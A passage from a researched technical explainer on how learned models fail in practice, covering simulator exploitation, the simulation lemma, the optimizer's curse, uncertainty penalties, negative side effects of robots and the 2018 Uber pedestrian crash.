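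At a temperature of 1.15, the chance of a fireball in the invented example rises to about 13 percent, and fireballs in the simulator also fly less predictably. A trick that depends on M making one particular sequence of predictions then tends to fail, while dodging still works. Too much randomness makes the simulated game too hard to learn from. At 1.30, the agent's score in the real game fell, although it also varied less from game to game.

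Most of the improvement came between temperatures of 0.50 and 1.00, where the researchers were only restoring the uncertainty that M had learned. The extra randomness at 1.15 added about 220 steps. Scores in the simulator fell at every increase in temperature, so someone who had only those scores would have chosen the controller trained at 0.10, which did worst in the real game.

### How much a small error can matter

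The simulation lemma, a standard result from reinforcement learning, bounds the difference between a policy's value in a real setting and its value in a model with the same states and actions. The value $V$ is the policy's expected total discounted reward. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $g^t$, where the discount $g$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, so $V$ is at most $R_{\max}/(1-g)$.

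The model's reward for any state and action is wrong by at most $e_R$. Its transition probabilities are wrong by at most $e_P$ in total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the true probability and the model's probability for any set of next states. If $\hat V$ is the policy's value in the model, then

$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{e_R}{1-g}+\frac{g\,e_P\,R_{\max}}{(1-g)^2}$$

The second term has a square because a wrong transition can occur at every step and can affect all the rewards that follow it. A reward error affects only its own step, so *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats transition errors as more serious.

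Suppose the rewards are exactly right, $R_{\max}$ is 1 and $e_P$ is 0.01, so each one-step prediction is at most 1 percent off. With $g=0.9$, which mainly weights the next ten or so steps, the bound is 0.9 out of a maximum value of 10. With $g=0.99$, which extends this to about a hundred steps, the bound is 99 out of a maximum of 100, so the model's estimate of the policy's value guarantees almost nothing.

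Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual proof overcounts the model's error. It counts another 1 percent of the probability as misplaced at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100 percent. Their corrected bound is the best possible, and for the same numbers it is about 0.83 at $g=0.9$ and 49.7 at $g=0.99$.

A pair of two-state worlds, one modeled and one real, reaches that limit. In both, a robot earns 1 point per step while it stands on a ledge and nothing after it falls. The model predicts that the robot will never fall, but in reality it has a 1 percent chance of falling at each step. With $g=0.99$, the value of standing on the ledge is 100 under the model and about 50.3 in reality. The model is 99 percent right about every step, but its value is nearly twice the true one because it leaves out a rare, irreversible event.

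Errors reach these worst-case bounds only if they all push the value in the same direction, but in practice many cancel out or concern things that don't affect the reward. The bounds are also hard to apply because $e_P$ is the largest error over all states and actions, including those that nobody has tried. The lemma assumes that the model and the real setting share one set of states, so it does not cover a model that lacks a category.

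Some later versions use the average error on recorded data instead of the maximum. They need another term for how much the new policy differs from the one that produced the data. In Take Cover, a random policy produced the data, so any policy good enough to solve the game had to differ from it greatly.

### Why a planner is drawn to favourable errors

The lemma concerns one fixed policy, but a planner compares many and picks the one with the highest predicted value. The model therefore tends to overestimate the value of the chosen plan, even if its errors average zero across all plans. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

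Suppose a delivery robot can take a familiar route worth 8 points or any of ten unfamiliar routes worth 6 points each. Its model values the familiar route correctly, but its estimate for each unfamiliar route is equally likely to be 3 points too high or 3 points too low, independently of the others. The robot takes the familiar route only if all ten estimates are too low, which happens one time in 1,024. Otherwise it picks a route that it values at 9 points and gets 6. With only one unfamiliar route to consider, it would make this mistake half the time, so searching more routes makes the mistake more likely.

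The optimizer's curse can occur even when all the options are equally good. The wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much.

Training in a learned simulator is risky because the simulator's errors persist from one game to the next. Averaging each controller's score over 16 games reduces the effect of luck, but if an error lets a certain movement extinguish fireballs every time, the controller can benefit from it in all 16. The evolutionary algorithm can then refine that movement over many generations.

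Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand and move less reliable estimates further. For example, if unfamiliar routes were usually worth about 6, the robot would lower an estimate of 9. But the planner needs a way to tell which of its estimates are unreliable.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

The main remedy in reinforcement learning is to estimate that unreliability and subtract it from the reward. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed a method of this kind for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns only from existing recordings. No new trials correct the model during training, so a policy can settle into regions where the model is wrong. Their method replaces the reward $r$ with

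$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the model is about action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The method comes with a guarantee. If $u$ is never smaller than the true transition error and $\lambda=g\,R_{\max}/(1-g)$, then a policy's value in the penalised model is never higher than its value in the real setting. A policy that looks good under the penalty really is at least that good.

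The guarantee requires a large penalty, though. With $g=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, $\lambda$ is 99, so an estimated error of 1 percent cancels nearly all the reward available in a step. Engineers usually tune $\lambda$ instead of using the value the guarantee requires. The true error is also unknown, and Yu and colleagues say they estimate it with heuristics.

The usual heuristic is an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same data from different random starting settings. Their outputs tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to differ where it is scarce. *UNIQ* (2026) cites experiments in which disagreement was low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. In the delivery robot example, if the networks' estimates differ by about 3 points on the unfamiliar routes and $\lambda$ is 1, the score of 9 drops to 6, and the robot takes the familiar route.

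The methods differ in what they measure and how they use it. According to *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the original MOPO based its penalty on the largest amount of noise that any ensemble member predicted. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-style methods as typically using disagreement between members. MOReL, which appeared at about the same time as MOPO, ends a simulated run with a heavy penalty once disagreement passes a threshold. MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states.

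All methods based on disagreement have the same weakness. Write the prediction of ensemble member $k$ as

$$f_k=f+b+n_k$$

where $f$ is the truth, $b$ is an error that all the members share and $n_k$ is the member's own error. The differences between members depend only on the $n_k$. The shared error $b$ cancels out, however large it is. Suppose five models for a vacuum cleaner all learned from homes without pets. Each of them predicts that driving over a brown patch and sucking will clean it. They agree, so the penalty is close to zero, and the route that smears dog mess through the house keeps its high score.

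Ensembles are therefore most useful where data is sparse. If there is no data, they give a warning only if their members happen to make different predictions. *Revisiting Design Choices* adds that neural networks' uncertainty estimates are notoriously hard to get right, and that these methods need accurate estimates on unfamiliar inputs because the new policy moves away from the data. Some later methods drop the uncertainty estimates and assign lower values to actions that the recordings do not support.

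### Learned models of robots and roads

By 2026, researchers were training real robots much as Ha and Schmidhuber had trained their game agent, and they ran into the same problem. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) taught a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it, training the policy entirely in a learned video model. At first, the policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, which made the simulated box jump into the hand. In another simulated run, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved toward it as if pulled by an invisible force.

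The researchers ran these faulty policies on the real robot, recorded what happened and retrained the model on the recordings. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, against 7 for a policy that imitated human demonstrations and 1 for a standard reinforcement learning method trained in the same video model. Ten attempts are too few to reveal rare failures. Correcting the model also required the robot to make each mistake in the real world, which is acceptable when it is lifting a cardboard box but would not be for a car driving in traffic.

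Amigo and colleagues also compared how uncertain their models were with how wrong they were. The ratio of the spread between sampled predictions to the actual error was 0.665 for the large model but only 0.275 for a smaller model used to help with training, which they call "confidently wrong". Policies trained in a version of the system without the large model failed every attempt on the real robots.

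Robot models can be too optimistic even before a policy starts to exploit them. Their training data consists mostly of successful demonstrations, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Happy Path* that predictions break down when a grasp is misaligned and the object tilts or slips. If such data contains only one action for each situation, a model can fit it perfectly without learning that a different action would have had a different outcome, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *World Models Dream of Success*.

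They measured the effect by altering the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early, and running the altered demonstrations to see which failed. In one set of simulated tasks, a released model scored 79 percent of 484 failures on the "success" side of its scale. After more training on the official data, the figure was 80 percent. When they added the altered demonstrations to the training data, it fell to between 30 and 43 percent across four training runs. With a physical arm, the number of failures whose predicted outcome looked more like success fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

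The repair had drawbacks. In the training run with the best result, the share of successful actions that the model wrongly marked as failures rose from 31 to 38 percent. On another set of tasks, the model marked only 2.5 percent of failures as successes, but it also marked 99 percent of successes as failures. A model that always predicts failure never marks a failure as a success, so Xu and colleagues argue for reporting both kinds of error.

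Optimism also matters when developers use a learned model to test a policy rather than train it. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared the success rates of four robot policies in learned models with their rates in a conventional simulator. The baseline model overrated the weakest policies most, because it showed failed grasps as successful. Based on a line fitted to the results, a policy that never succeeded in the simulator would have a success rate of about 9 percent in the baseline model. Training on altered actions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Even an accurate success rate is not enough to judge safety. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether a model also reproduces the kinds of error a policy makes and the conditions under which it starts to fail.

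The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends a harder test, in which a policy searches for errors in the model that it can exploit. This happened by accident in Take Cover. The test can find faults that a comparison with recorded data misses, but somebody still has to recognise them as faults. That is easy on video when a fireball vanishes or a box jumps, but much harder when a stopping distance is slightly wrong.

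Wang and colleagues describe driving models that predict which parts of the space around a car will soon be occupied, and warn that such models can miss rare objects, hidden objects and situations that could develop in several ways. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few crashes, so a model trained on them might predict safe outcomes too often, as the robot models do with successful grasps. The robot experiments make this plausible but do not measure it in driving models. Developers have reason to find out, since companies such as Waymo use simulated rare scenes, and any proof of safety that relies on a world model depends on that model being right. Wang and colleagues add that a simulated test is good evidence only if the simulator is sufficiently independent of the system under test. If both learned from the same recordings, a hazard missing from the recordings may be missing from both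 the car's predictions and the simulated test.

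## A robot that pushes a box across a rug

The game agent in Take Cover failed because its simulator mispredicted the game. A robot can also do harm when it correctly predicts everything its task requires. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model covers where the box is, how it moves and how long each push takes. The robot's designers overlooked that the box dirties any rug it crosses, so the robot takes the shortest route even if that route crosses a rug.

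The researchers wanted a remedy that works once the robot is in use, without engineers having to withdraw it and rebuild its model. They tested two, one in which the robot learns a penalty from feedback and one in which a person rearranges the room.

### What counts as a negative side effect

The study defines a negative side effect as an event that occurs with probability $N(\zeta,E)$ when the robot follows a trajectory $\zeta=(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n)$, its sequence of states and actions, in an environment $E$. The definition includes the environment because the same pushes are harmless in a room without a rug. A separate function gives the penalty, which depends on the user's tolerance, since one household may mind the same stain more than another. Neither function is available to the robot at the start.

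A side effect is Markovian if it appears immediately after a single action in a single state, such as when the rug gets dirty as soon as the box touches it. A side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task with $N=0$ on every trajectory it can produce.

In their overview in *AI Magazine*, Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties. The last column shows where the box-pushing study falls.

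| Property | Possible values | Box-pushing study |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Mild or severe, never safety-critical |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | The robot cannot undo the damage |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Both |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Common |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Deterministic |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | The robot may observe only the penalty |
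| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Never prevents the task |

These properties affect the choice of remedy. If a self-driving car fails to detect a construction worker's hand gestures, the side effect is safety-critical, and engineers have to redesign the model and retest it. A car that splashes pedestrians could stay in service while it learns to slow down. Exclusivity affects how soon anyone notices a side effect. One that stops the robot from finishing its task is fairly easy to identify, but a robot that dirties a rug can still get a perfect score for delivering the box.

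### Planning with the task first and the rug second

The robot learns to spare the rug in three steps:

1. It collects data on side effects from a person's feedback or from its own exploration.
2. It trains a predictor that estimates the penalty for actions nobody has judged. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees.
3. It plans again with two objectives, putting the task first and the penalty second.

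The new model keeps the old states, actions, transition probabilities and task reward, and adds the learned penalty as a second reward function. Because the two rewards are separate, bad feedback about rugs cannot corrupt the task reward.

Ranking objectives in strict order is called lexicographic planning, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then their second. Under a completely strict order, the robot would use the penalty only to choose between equally fast routes. The researchers therefore add a slack, $\delta$, the amount of expected task reward the robot may give up to reduce the penalty.

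Suppose three routes lead to the goal, each step takes one unit of time, and each rug square on the route carries a penalty of 10.

| Route | Steps | Rug squares | Penalty | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 3 | 30 | 0 |
| Short detour | 12 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Long detour | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With a slack of 0, the robot must take the direct route and incurs a penalty of 30. A slack of 2 lets it take the short detour, which cuts the penalty to 10, and a slack of 4 lets it avoid the rug. The first two extra steps lower the penalty by 20 and the next two by only 10, but the planner uses any slack that lowers the penalty, however slightly. A householder who would rather have one dirty square than wait two more steps should set the slack to 2.

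The study includes an algorithm for finding the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. It first plans a route with every action available, which takes the robot 10 steps here. It then disables every action that causes a side effect and plans again, which gives a route of 14 steps. The slack is the difference, 4. If no route remains, as when a rug covers the whole floor, the algorithm returns infinity and the user has to choose a slack. The algorithm requires the set of actions that cause side effects as input, so the robot has to learn them first.

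A common alternative is to multiply the penalty by a weight $w$, add it to the number of steps, and have the robot minimize the total. The three routes score $10+30w$, $12+10w$ and $14$. The robot takes the direct route if $w$ is below 0.1, the long detour if it is above 0.2, and the short detour in between. To choose $w$, the user has to decide how many extra steps avoiding a stain is worth. A slack is easier to understand because it is in the same unit as the task, and it limits how much performance the robot can lose.

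This example compares whole routes and does not discount later steps. The study's planner applies a discount $g$ and enforces the slack separately in each state. It keeps an action $a$ in state $s$ only if

$$\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-Q(s,a)\le(1-g)\,\delta$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected task reward from taking $a$ and then acting optimally for the task. If the robot loses at most $\eta$ at every step, its total discounted loss is at most $\eta+g\eta+g^2\eta+\dots=\eta/(1-g)$. An allowance of $(1-g)\,\delta$ per state therefore keeps the total within $\delta$.

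This rule is very cautious because the robot cannot combine the losses allowed in separate states and use them in the one state where it needs them. The study used $g=0.95$, so a slack of 4 allows a loss of only 0.2 in each state. If the direct route is a straight line, stepping aside adds two steps and loses about 1.17 at the start of the route after discounting, so the planner rules it out. The robot could step aside only if the slack exceeded 23, more than twice the length of the direct route.

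*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this weakness on two tiny grids. The robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box in a sheet, which would use up the entire slack of 5. The per-state planner never wrapped the box, even with a perfect model of the side effects, because wrapping exceeded its allowance in every state. A planner that limited only the total loss wrapped the box and kept the rug clean.

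### Which kinds of feedback worked

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested their method in two simulated domains, with five instances of each on 15 by 15 grids, and averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution. In the box-pushing domain, the penalty was 10 for pushing the box over one kind of surface and 5 for another. The other domain was a version of the puddle problem. Each square counted 1 against the car if it drove fast and 2 if it drove slowly. Driving fast through a puddle carried a penalty of 5, or 10 if pedestrians were nearby. The car could always avoid splashing by slowing down.

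The robot or car learned about the penalties in five ways:

- With random queries, it picked states and actions at random and received the exact penalty for each. This reduced side effects considerably with 500 queries, but people would find it hard to put an exact number on an isolated action.
- With approval, the feedback only accepted or rejected randomly chosen actions. Strict approval, which rejected every side effect, also did well with 500 queries. Lenient approval did worse because it rejected only severe side effects, so the robot never learned about mild ones.
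- With corrections, a supervisor stopped the robot at each unacceptable action and named a better one. This method needed the fewest samples, but it requires someone to watch the robot constantly.
- With demonstrations, the robot compared a complete run by a person with its own plan. Wherever the two differed, it assumed that its own action caused a side effect.
- With exploration, the robot took random actions in a simulator with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. All three settings gave similar results and needed a reasonable number of runs. The robot mostly explored near its usual route, which is also where it most needed to know about side effects.

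Learning from demonstrations was better than not learning at all, but it didn't always minimise side effects, even with more demonstrations. In the rug example, a careful person takes the long detour, so the demonstration contains no data about rug squares. It differs from the robot's plan at the squares where the person steps aside, which are bare floor. A difference may also mean nothing, since two people can walk around a table on opposite sides. Demonstrations also cannot show how severe a side effect is, and the person's route may be slower than the robot's slack allows.

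In rooms with no clean route, the researchers set the slack to 15 percent of the expected task cost. Strict approval did worse there because it gives every side effect the same penalty, so a robot that has to cross a rug has no reason to choose the kind where it does less damage. Demonstrations did about as well as the other methods in these rooms.

Each format has weaknesses, so combining them may help. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method for collecting feedback in different formats in different regions of the state space. In four simulated domains, the method reduced both avoidable and unavoidable side effects.

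The 2022 study also varied the slack from 40 to 100 percent of the value its algorithm calculated. As the slack grew, penalties tended to fall and performance on the task worsened only slightly. Srivastava and colleagues got much worse results from the same kind of planner. With slacks of 15 to 25 percent, it caused side effects in about 97 percent of box-pushing runs and in every driving run, even with a perfect model of the side effects. The results are not directly comparable. The later study used a discount of 0.99, which makes the allowance in each state five times smaller, and it counted any run with at least one side effect, while the earlier study averaged the penalties. Still, the later results suggest that a planner needs to control the total loss to use its slack well.

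In most of these experiments, the robot's state included the type of surface under the box, so its model had a category for the rug and lacked only the penalty for dirtying it. When the researchers removed the surface type, so that the robot could learn only from whether it was pushing the box, it did worse at avoiding side effects.

Without the surface type, the robot can't distinguish a push across bare floor from a push across the rug, so it receives contradictory feedback about what looks like the same action. If three in ten of the pushes it learned from were on the rug, its best estimate is a penalty of 3 for every push. This gives the direct route a predicted penalty of 30 and the long detour a predicted penalty of 42, so the robot goes straight across the rug. More feedback of the same kind would only make it more certain of the average.

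### Changing the room instead of the robot

Environment shaping avoids this problem because the robot does not have to learn anything about rugs. Companies already adapt buildings to help robots. Amazon, for example, covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare and turned air-conditioning units to blow to the side. Saisubramanian and colleagues use the same approach to reduce side effects.

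The robot first plans its task and shares some sample runs. A person, whom the study calls the designer, uses the runs to work out the robot's policy $\pi$ and estimate the penalty in the present room $E$. From a list of possible changes, the designer then picks the change $\omega$ with the highest value of

$$U(\omega)=R_N(\pi,E)-R_N(\pi,E_\omega)-C(\omega)$$

where $R_N$ is the penalty, $E_\omega$ is the room after the change and $C(\omega)$ is the cost of making it. The robot plans again for the changed room. If it can no longer reach its goal within its slack, the designer rejects the change and tries another. The process ends when the penalty is low enough, when the list runs out or when no change is worth its cost.

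In the study, removing a rug cost 0.4 per square and covering it with a protective sheet cost 0.2. If the rug in the example covers 12 squares, the sheet costs 2.4 and avoids a penalty of 30, for a net gain of 27.6. Removing the rug would gain 25.2, so the designer chooses the sheet. Either way, the robot takes its 10-step route, because its task model contains nothing about rugs. Fencing off the rug would force it onto the 14-step route, which is acceptable only with a slack of at least 4. The sheet also works when the rug covers the whole floor and no policy could avoid crossing it.

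The designer could choose from 24 possible changes to the room and needed at most five sample runs to find one that avoided all side effects without altering the robot's route. In a second domain, a car drove over potholes, and the possible changes included filling them and lowering the speed limit. After seeing ten runs, a designer who could evaluate every change eliminated the side effects, while a designer limited to four evaluations only reduced them. Learning from feedback failed in both domains because the state description left out the rugs and potholes.

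Shaping requires a designer who can predict what the robot will do and has the skill and authority to make the changes. While a householder can move a rug, few car owners can fill a pothole. A permanent change may also interfere with the robot's next task or with another robot in the same space.

### Penalising change and asking permission

Some methods try to prevent damage before anyone has reported any by giving the robot a general reason to leave things alone. In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalises the robot for making other states harder to reach than they would be from a baseline state. For example, if the robot breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact. In 2020, Turner and colleagues generalised this idea as attainable utility, which penalises changes in how well the robot could pursue a set of auxiliary goals.

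The results depend heavily on the baseline, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes three options. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot may be penalized when someone else walks over the rug in muddy shoes. If it is the state that would exist had the robot never acted, the robot is not penalized for the mud, but it may be penalized repeatedly for the same action. A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so a single effect counts once and standing still incurs no penalty.

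The baselines do not distinguish damage from improvement. Wiping a stain off the rug changes the room, and so does delivering the box. Shah and colleagues (2019) addressed this by inferring people's preferences from how they had already arranged their surroundings. A clean rug in a busy room suggests that someone takes care of it. To infer this, the robot needs to know how the room would have changed if nobody had cared.

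Saisubramanian and colleagues tested a modified version of relative reachability. It did poorly when the robot had learned about side effects from random queries, no matter how many it made. With a perfect model of the side effects, it did much better and sometimes nearly matched the best possible result. An impact penalty therefore still depends on knowing what an action changes.

The robot can also prevent damage by asking people. In a method that Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed in 2018, the robot starts with a list of features that it is not sure it is allowed to change, such as the cleanliness of the rug or the position of a chair. It first looks for a plan that changes none of them. If it finds one, it carries it out without asking. Otherwise it asks about a limited number of features, choosing the questions that best limit its possible regret, and plans again. In a later version, the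 robot stops work if it finds that it cannot avoid side effects, whereas the slack method would let it dirty the rug and deliver the box.

Klassen and colleagues study the problem in symbolic planning, where a model describes the world with facts that can be true or false. They define a side effect as any real-world change that a plan causes and that is not part of the goal. This includes harmless and useful changes, so a planner needs a way to identify the bad ones. One of their planners minimises the number of facts that change. Others minimise how many goals become unreachable for other agents, such as the beaver and raccoon whose path the oil blocked. These planners can ignore a harmless change, but someone has to list the other agents' possible goals.

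They add that users may misunderstand the terms in a learned model. For example, a user might tell a robot to avoid "small" objects without knowing which objects the model classifies as small. Users may also expect the robot to infer unstated rules, as another person would.

Klassen and colleagues point to a method that could avoid side effects the model cannot represent. The planner offers several plans, and the user picks one. If one plan has the robot push the box across the rug, the user can reject it, even though the model contains no facts about rugs. But people do not have time to check every plan, and they can only reject a plan for harms they foresee.

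Each approach needs different information or help before it can work:

| Approach | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Feedback with slack | State features that separate harmful actions from harmless ones, and a source of feedback |
| Environment shaping | A person who can predict the robot's behaviour and change its surroundings |
| Relative reachability | A baseline and a good model of which states can lead to which |
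| Attainable utility | A baseline, auxiliary goals and a state description that captures the damage |
| Asking about features | A list of the features that might matter, and someone who can answer |
| Protecting other agents' goals | A list of those goals and a model of what could block them |

### How far the results extend

The feedback method is meant for harm that people can tolerate. Because the task comes first, the robot dirties the rug whenever no clean route fits within the slack. Putting the task first would be wrong if a child were lying on the rug. The researchers acknowledge that avoiding harm would have to come before the task when side effects are safety-critical.

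The experiments were also much simpler than a real home. Each harmful action always caused the same damage immediately, and the robot could ask up to 7,000 questions. Few householders would answer that many, and some of their answers would be late or wrong. Saisubramanian and colleagues say in their overview that the field relied on toy problems, and they set up a public repository of real incidents to provide more realistic test cases.

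The robot could explore in a simulator without troubling the householder, but the simulator's designers must already have specified the penalty for a dirty rug. The method is therefore most useful when people can recognise a harm as soon as they see it and the robot can already perceive what causes it. It helps much less with the unknown unknowns that Dietterich described, because the robot has no way to represent them.

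### Harm that builds up, comes late or involves several robots

Some side effects depend on a whole journey. A passenger might accept an occasional splash but object if the car speeds through puddle after puddle. No single action causes the harm, so the 2022 feedback method works here only if it can divide the harm into penalties for each action. Srivastava and colleagues used a finite state controller, a small machine whose few internal states summarise what has happened so far. In their driving test, going fast through puddles on more than a quarter of the route was a mild side effect, and doing so near pedestrians was a severe one. A controller with seven internal states learned from 300 recorded trips to classify new trips with 89 percent accuracy. A planner that used it avoided both kinds of side effect in every simulated trip.

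In the box-pushing version, a slack of 20 percent was enough to avoid all side effects, but with 15 percent the planner found no solution. The controller could learn because every recorded trip was labeled for its side effects. People also had to supply the high-level features, such as "puddle with pedestrians", that the controller used to describe each step.

Labels are harder to get when harm takes months to appear or is spread across many people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that just noticing such harm may require sustained attention, and suggests long-term tracking of how people use AI agents in many applications.

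A penalty meant to prevent a repeat of a late harm can also fade too soon. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) observes that many safety mechanisms use a penalty that fades while nothing bad is happening. If the penalty shrinks by a tenth at every step, for example, only about half a percent remains after 50 steps, and the agent may then repeat the harmful behaviour. The paper proposes keeping a lasting record in the environment that influences what happens next, without changing the form of the agent's observations. Like environment shaping, this acts on the agent's surroundings instead of relying on its memory.

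Repairing harm that was not prevented can also have side effects. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) sets out criteria for comparing how well software agents repair damage on a computer. One criterion is whether the agent causes new harm, such as downtime, during the repair. One evaluator criticised an agent for not checking whether its fix had worked or had caused further problems.

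Several robots can cause harm together even if each is harmless alone. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf leaves room for people in a narrow corridor, but several at once may block it. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, use a central monitor that calculates a joint penalty and divides it among the robots. For each robot, it works out how much lower the penalty could have been if that robot had, say, carried a smaller shelf. Leaving out a tiny constant, robot $i$'s blame score is

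$$b_i=\tfrac12\left(R_{\max}+R-R_i^{\min}\right)$$

where $R$ is the joint penalty, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible penalty and $R_i^{\min}$ is the lowest that robot $i$ could have achieved by changing only its own part. The robots share the penalty in proportion to their scores. Suppose $R$ and $R_{\max}$ are both 10, robot A could have cut the penalty to 4, and robot B could not have reduced it at all. Their scores are 8 and 5, so A receives about 6.2 points of the penalty and B about 3.8. B still pays more than a third for something it could not have improved.

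Each robot then plans again, putting its own task first and its share of the penalty second. In a test with two real robots, the share of harmful states fell from about 40 percent to about 10 percent. The layout of the test area made some harm unavoidable. A method that treats the other robots as part of the environment did worse than no method, at about 47 percent, because it gave each robot a smaller penalty and therefore a weaker incentive to avoid harm. The monitor must be given the harmful combinations of actions in advance or learn them from people. Warehouse managers who have never thought about blocked corridors would still have to find out about them from their staff.

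## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

The box-pushing robot could learn from its mistakes because they only dirtied rugs, but a car's mistakes can kill people. The car's model must therefore be adequate before it enters traffic, or something must reveal the gap in time to prevent harm. Neither condition was met when an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental driving system. The woman, 49, was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry, the streetlights were on, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

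The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

### From first detection to impact

The software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then assigned the object a goal typical of its class, such as following its lane, and combined this with the object's tracking history, the record of where it had been. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes three exceptions:

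- If an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier tracking history.
- An object in the class "other" had no goal. The software treated it as stationary, and as no obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's speed, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

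It never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
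| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right around her. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

The software then classified the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as one that required deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path, without alerting the driver. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver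 turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Without the one-second delay, the crash would have been less severe, but it would still have happened. Braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 43 mph needs about 27 metres to stop, and this one had about 22 metres left. Because of the limit on how fast braking could build up, the car would also have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted braking. By a rough calculation, a car that began braking at once under both limits would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph.

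The software lost far more time before the emergency. When radar first detected the woman, she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central median. By 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, about 20 feet from the kerb, so she was walking at nearly 6 feet per second. At that speed, a straight path would take her into the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact, and lidar found her partly in it at 1.5 seconds. Predicting this requires only her positions, not her classification. At 3.9 seconds, the car was still 243 feet away and could have stopped by braking at about 3 m/s², less than half the permitted limit.

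### Why the rules looked reasonable

The prediction rules have plausible justifications. Most objects in a traffic lane are vehicles that stay in it, so a goal based on the lane gives a good forecast before the software has tracked them for long. If a change of class usually means that the tracker has confused two objects, the old positions belong to a different object and should be discarded. Many unidentifiable objects on a road are debris, which doesn't move. If the software assigned the goal of crossing to everyone beside the road, the car would keep braking for people who were just standing there.

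All these rules work well if the software soon settles on the right class. The woman was walking a bicycle, so she looked partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, and the software kept reclassifying her. Each time, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways and predicted either that she was stationary or that she would follow the lane. None of the goals it could assign her matched what she was doing.

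Uber knew that jaywalkers were a hazard. Its training course taught drivers to watch for them, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. The hazard was not one of Dietterich's unknown unknowns, because people at Uber knew about it even though the company's prediction software did not represent it.

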